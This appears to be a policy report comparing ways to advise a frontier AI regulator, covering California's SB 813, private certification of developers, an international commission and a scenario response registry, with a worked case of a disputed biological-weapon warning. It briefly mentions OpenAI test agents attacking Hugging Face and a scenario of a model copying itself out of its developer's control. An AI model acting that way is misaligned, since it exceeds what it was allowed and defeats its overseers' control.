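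Researchers can trace how the definition of AI in European law came to resemble the OECD's. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding principles on AI in 2019 after consulting a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined AI partly through a list of programming techniques. By 2024 legislators had dropped the list and adopted a definition very close to the OECD's, and the Act's preamble says the definition should align with the work of international organisations.

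The earlier draft shows what the EU would otherwise have adopted, evidence of a kind the IGF mostly lacks. But it doesn't prove that the influence ran in only one direction, because the OECD revised its definition in 2023, while the EU was negotiating the Act, and European governments took part in both discussions.

Researchers could do the same for other bodies by searching laws and company policies for ideas or wording that first appeared in an IGF message or a Partnership on AI document. They would also have to look for earlier sources, since a forum often repeats what its participants already believe. Interviewing the people who drafted a law would help, especially without revealing which forum is being studied. Where a forum pays for officials to attend, researchers could compare the later work of officials who narrowly won a grant with the work of officials who narrowly missed one.

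The organisers could make the claim easier to test by saying in advance what they expect to change and by when. For example, the UN Dialogue could announce that it wants countries to share a definition of a serious AI incident by 2028, and then count how many had adopted it. But a regulator with three weeks to decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate would need advisers it must answer before the model is released.

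## Designs for advising a frontier AI regulator

A regulator could use any of four designs to get advice in those three weeks. An open forum takes comments from anyone. A consensus committee has a seat for each interest, such as companies, workers and civil society. An expert committee is a small standing group of specialists who answer technical questions. A paired design combines an expert committee with a separate stakeholder body that comments on values and trade-offs, such as how long a useful product should wait for a small reduction in risk.

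All four designs have rough precedents. The Internet Governance Forum is an open forum, and ICANN's policy council has seats for different interests. SSAC, ICANN's security committee, works much like the expert committee. The paired design comes closest to the EU's AI Act, which sets up a scientific panel and a separate advisory forum.

### The rules of each body

A name like "expert committee" leaves most of the important choices open. The rules in this table are hypothetical, though some are based on existing bodies or bills.

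| Rule | Open forum | Consensus committee | Expert committee | Paired design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anyone can take part; the regulator picks a chair | The government and the legislature fill seven seats | The legislature picks nine people from an open call, for one five-year term | The legislature picks nine experts the same way; stakeholder groups pick their own members |
| Pay | Participants cover their own costs | Companies pay their members; the state pays the rest | A levy on all developers goes into a common fund | The common fund pays both bodies |
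| Conflicts of interest | Speakers name their employer | Members declare interests but still take part | No job, shares or grants from a developer in the past two years; members with other ties to a case step aside | The same rule for experts; stakeholders declare interests |
| Confidential evidence | None | Only the five members who don't represent a business see it | All members without a conflict see it, by legal right | Experts see it; stakeholders get a summary with the secrets removed |
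| Dissent | Every comment is public | The chair lists who disagreed and why | Members sign their dissents | Experts sign dissents; stakeholder groups publish their own statements |
| Deadline in urgent cases | 18 days | 18 days | 14 days | 14 days for experts, 16 for stakeholders |
| Regulator's reply, due before release | To the main points | To the agreed text, or to each position | To each recommendation and dissent | To experts and stakeholders separately |

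The seats on the consensus committee come from a commission that California's legislature considered in 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill, reports that in one draft the governor chose five of the seven members. Encode, an advocacy group, objected that this could give one branch of government too much influence, so the bill's author agreed to let the legislature choose two. The governor would then have picked people from a larger AI business and a smaller one, an accountant, and an academic who studies AI safety. The Speaker of the Assembly would have picked someone from civil society, and a Senate committee someone to represent workers. The attorney general would have had the last seat.

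The business seats were open to any company that "develops or deploys" AI, so a supermarket chain with a chatbot could have held one. California's Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough to set standards for everything from health care to transport. A committee that advised only on frontier models would have a narrower task, but just one of these seven seats requires experience in AI safety research. The California commission would have written standards for auditors. The rule that members must reach consensus is an invented addition.

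The table's terms for the experts' access draw on those that Anthropic proposed for outside evaluators in June 2026, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes. Evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and get reasonable answers to their questions. They could not disclose confidential details but could otherwise generally publish their concerns. Anthropic also suggested public or pooled funding, so that no evaluator depends on a single developer.

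A legislature could give any of these bodies a deadline and a right to a reply, so this comparison assumes all four have both. Otherwise it would favour whichever body had the stronger legal position. Other differences are inherent in the designs. An open forum can't keep information confidential, and a committee whose members are chosen to represent interested groups can't exclude people for having a stake in the outcome. The strict conflict-of-interest rule for experts would exclude many people who understand frontier models, because they have recently worked for a developer or taken its grants.

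### A disputed warning before a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on day 21. On day 0, an outside evaluator tells the developer and the regulator that the model may seriously help people trying to make a biological weapon. In the evaluator's tests, untrained people got past problems that would normally have stopped them. The developer replies that the evaluator tested an early version without the final safeguards, and that published papers offer much of the same help.

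All the timings in this case are assumptions. Each advisory body already exists. The model goes on sale unless the regulator acts, and the regulator can delay the release but doesn't have to wait for advice. Repeating the tests on the version the developer plans to release takes six days.

| Day | Open forum | Consensus committee | Expert committee | Paired design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff draft a notice that reveals nothing dangerous | All seven members hear of the dispute; five get the file | All nine members hear of it; two step aside over conflicts | As for the expert committee; the chair of the stakeholder body also hears that a case is open |
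| 4 | The notice goes out without the model's name | The five look for a specialist to repeat the tests | Two teams start testing | Two teams start testing |
| 10 | Commenters guess which model it is | A specialist, hired on day 8, is testing | Experts question the evaluator and the developer | Experts question the evaluator and the developer |
| 12 | Comments continue | Testing continues | Experts draft their advice | Stakeholders get a summary of the results |
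| 14 | Comments close | Members start drafting | Advice and dissents reach the regulator | The experts' advice and dissents reach the regulator |
| 16 | Staff write a summary | Members argue over the text | The regulator prepares its reply | The stakeholders' comments reach the regulator |
| 18 | The summary reaches the regulator | An agreed text or a list of positions reaches the regulator | The regulator can ask follow-up questions | The regulator can ask follow-up questions |

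In all four versions the regulator replies and decides on day 20.

The open forum can't examine the warning, because publishing exactly where the model helps would assist the people the regulator is worried about. The developer can delay the process somewhat by disputing the wording of the notice. After that, nobody can block the summary, but the regulator mostly learns how cautious people want it to be. A researcher might recognise the kind of test and point out a flaw in it, which would be valuable but depends on luck. Anyone can read the comments later, but they won't show whether the warning was right.

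One weakness of the consensus committee in this case is that its two business members can hold up the text without having read the evidence. They won't necessarily side with the developer, since one may work for a competitor that would gain from a delay. The chair must report by day 18, so neither can stall until time runs out. The regulator might learn that five members want to postpone the release by a month and two object. It would then know who would be unhappy with each decision, but not whether the final safeguards work. The public can later check each member's position but not the test results.

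The consensus committee is slow here mainly because it lacks staff. If it kept testers on contract, it would save about four days and could finish at nearly the same time as the experts, although the argument over the text would remain.

The expert committee might tell the regulator that the safeguards blocked most of the help, but that testers got around them in two of twenty attempts. Six of the seven remaining members might call this serious, while the seventh argues in a signed dissent that the testers were unusually skilled. A dissenter can't delay the advice, but the developer can by handing over the release version late. The regulator can also avoid awkward advice by never asking for it. To prevent this, the evaluator could have the right to send its report directly to the committee. On release day, the public would see the question, an outline of the method, the advice, the dissent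 and the regulator's reply. The test records could be published two years later, with anything still dangerous removed.

The regulator would still have to judge whether two successes in twenty attempts are too many, and the stakeholder body in the paired design can help it decide. Medical researchers might explain what they would lose if the release were late, and another group might propose giving the model only to vetted laboratories at first. Their comments can't delay the experts' advice, which the regulator already has. The public gets a second set of published arguments to compare with the regulator's reasons. The main drawback is that more people learn about a weakness in an unreleased model, although the summary leaves out how to exploit it.

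Facts and values can't be fully separated here, because the experts must decide what counts as "serious help" before they start testing. The stakeholder body would do better to debate that definition before a case arises, when it doesn't yet know which company the answer will hurt. Early debate matters even more if testing is slow. If the tests took twelve days, the experts' advice would arrive on day 20 and the stakeholders' comments on day 22, after the release. The regulator would then need standing advice on how much doubt justifies a delay.

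A developer that withheld the model for a week would similarly push the experts' advice back to release day. No choice of members can solve this problem. A better remedy is a rule that delays the release by one day for each day the developer is late in giving access, so that the developer bears the consequences of its own delay.

### Private bodies that certify developers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a well-developed American proposal, recommends certification instead of advice. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

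Ball justifies this protection by arguing that nobody can sue the telephone company for a caller's fraud, and that AI will become as basic to other activities as the telephone. The protection does not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, so it would probably not have applied to OpenAI when its test agents attacked Hugging Face.

Ball wants several private bodies to compete, partly because a single regulator tends to become more complicated and expensive over time. One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient body. Ball replies that the commission can revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company that body certified then loses protection. If a lax body certifies companies A and B, and B's model causes a disaster, A can lose its protection too, so both companies have a reason to avoid that body.

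This gives developers a reason to care about one another's safety, but it may also make the commission reluctant to revoke a body's licence. If that body had certified most of the industry, revocation would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the penalty blunt and wants the commission to reserve it for serious misconduct, which leaves less to deter ordinary laxity. He suggests keeping the private bodies independent by requiring staff to sell their shares in developers, barring people who recently worked in the industry from boards, and capping the proportion of staff they make up.

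#### What became of SB 813

California's SB 813 proposed a similar plan. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), an analysis for an April 2025 hearing, describes the early version of the bill. The attorney general would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. Despite the organizations' name, the bill did not reserve seats on them for stakeholders. Almost any entity could apply, and the criteria concerned its staff, its plan and its independence from the AI industry. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that the bill left companies out.

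In its analysis, the committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not hold the company or the developer liable. The committee also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of these certifiers, and Ball was a fellow there when he wrote his paper. A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency.

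The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to weaken the protection so that courts would presume a certified developer had taken due care unless evidence showed otherwise. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the legislature later removed the presumption and replaced the attorney general with the state commission. It then dropped the commission too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026.

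The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is close to the 2025 position of the Consumer Attorneys of California, who argued that courts could already take good safety standards into account without a special shield for companies.

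Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January (*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). But the scheme no longer offers what Ball saw as the main reason for developers to join. They may still want an audit to reassure customers or to comply with another law.

The auditors may also lack independence, since the company they assess can pay them. The law partly addresses this by requiring reasonable market rates and banning any payment that depends on the result. It also requires the agency to decide when to suspend an auditor over a conflict of interest. But a developer can still hire a more agreeable auditor the following year.

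The law's one advisory element requires the agency to convene working groups on standards and criteria. These groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must report their findings to the legislature, but it doesn't have to explain why it rejected any of them. On paper, these groups are less entitled to a response than SSAC is at ICANN.

#### Related bills in 2026

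CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed a companion bill the same day, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Other states have considered similar ideas. *H.B. 628* (Maisva, 2026) describes an Ohio bill that would license verification organisations and create an AI safety advisory council in the attorney general's office. *House Bill 628* (Ohio House of Representatives, 2026) lists March committee hearings on the bill and includes Fathom among its supporters. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia ordered a study of verification organisations in April, and Connecticut's legislature later passed a voluntary pilot programme, which Fathom also welcomed.

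Two proposals go further by making audits compulsory. According to the Assembly Committee's July analysis, the Illinois legislature had passed a bill requiring yearly independent audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The governor had signalled that he would sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would also require audits. A federal centre would license the auditors, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year.

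TechNet objected that states were adopting different and possibly incompatible standards. To reduce this problem, California's law directs the agency to align its criteria with existing ones and to accept equivalent audits where practicable. That should reduce paperwork, but it can't settle disagreements between states over how safe a model must be.

A certificate would not have settled the hypothetical case either. Even if an auditor had approved the developer's procedures months earlier, the regulator would still need to know whether this model's safeguards work.

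### An international commission

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, propose an advisory body called the Commission on Frontier AI in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. It would bring governments and experts together to assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. Its leadership would have broad geographic representation, its working groups would consist mostly of scientists, and a clear buffer would separate the scientists from politicians.

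They also describe a separate governance organisation that would set international standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. That body would be a regulator, or close to one.

Ho and colleagues themselves raise the main objections to the commission. A recent assessment by the climate panel drew on 14,000 scientific papers, whereas in 2023 there was still little research on the risks of advanced AI. Without an established science to rely on, government-nominated experts would find it harder to resist political pressure. Ho and colleagues suggest that the commission could encourage research through workshops and a shared conceptual framework. But they conclude that a commission seeking broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that less formal scientific panels might keep up with the field better. The UN's scientific panel and the International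 AI Safety Report have since taken on some of the work proposed for the commission.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, add that a central body is slow to set up and may be easier to capture, because lobbyists have only one place to go. To show that talks slow down as more parties join, they cite trade negotiations that took eight months with 19 countries in 1947 and 91 months with 125 parties from 1986. But they also argue that separate bodies can favour powerful companies and states, which can afford to send people to many of them while smaller groups cannot. They think much depends on design, and that expiry dates and periodic renegotiation can stop a central body from becoming rigid.

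An international commission could not have answered the regulator within 21 days, but it could have agreed beforehand on how to measure a model's help with weapons. The evaluator and the developer would then have had less to argue about.

### Response plans filed before a crisis

Developers' safety policies mostly cover how each company will prevent harm, with little on how companies and governments should respond together if prevention fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a Scenario Response Registry to fill this gap. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control but failing to improve itself further. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources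 they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

The registry would mainly coordinate, but it would also have an advisory role, because an independent technical panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios and write the rules for auditing plans. Other parts of the design are closer to regulation. A company with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

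Companies have good reasons to resist, as Mengesha acknowledges. Preparing costs them money while most of the benefit goes to others, and a written trigger limits their freedom to negotiate later. A badly chosen trigger can also cause false alarms. He answers that the registry should be judged against the present lack of coordination, so it need not guarantee that everyone will cooperate. This is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that companies would file honest plans. He would also let the authority keep the plans themselves confidential, so outsiders might be unable to tell a serious plan from an empty one.

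If the developer in the invented case had already filed such a plan, stating what it would do if an outside evaluator reported that its model helped with weapons, the regulator could have held it to that commitment from day 0, while the experts ran their tests.

### The Tony Blair Institute's reforms

In *Revitalising Global Internet Governance* (2022), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, the journalist Kieren McCarthy argues that the Internet bodies need better advice about their own work. He spoke to people who had run or taken part in these bodies and found that the bodies coordinated poorly, had little strategic direction and were taking longer to make decisions. Many of the Internet's founders still held senior positions, and term limits had not helped because founders moved from one board to another.

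He proposes four reforms. A new coordination body would speak for the technical organisations and gather their expertise but have no authority over them. An independent review body, modelled on national audit offices, would examine the organisations' past decisions. The Internet Governance Forum would identify problems that no organisation was handling and prepare them for others to take up. The technical organisations would open their leadership to newcomers and measure who actually takes part.

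None of these bodies would regulate or certify anyone. The review body would only advise. It would have its own reliable funding, professional staff and a strict conflict-of-interest policy.

McCarthy expects resistance because people in these organisations tend to see any new central body as an attempt to take control, so he gives the coordination body no authority and limits the reviewers to advice on past actions. The Internet bodies already have more advice than they can handle, including hundreds of recommendations from earlier reviews. McCarthy argues that professional auditors would reduce the load by taking over work from tired volunteers and showing which changes matter most. Auditors could plausibly improve the reviews, but good recommendations can still stall, as many from ICANN's 2021 security review did, and McCarthy does not propose requiring the organisations to reply to them.

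An AI regulator could use this kind of reviewer alongside any of the four advisory designs. A year after the disputed release, the reviewer could open the confidential file and compare the experts' prediction with what people had managed to do with the model. It could also check whether the regulator's published reasons matched its internal emails.
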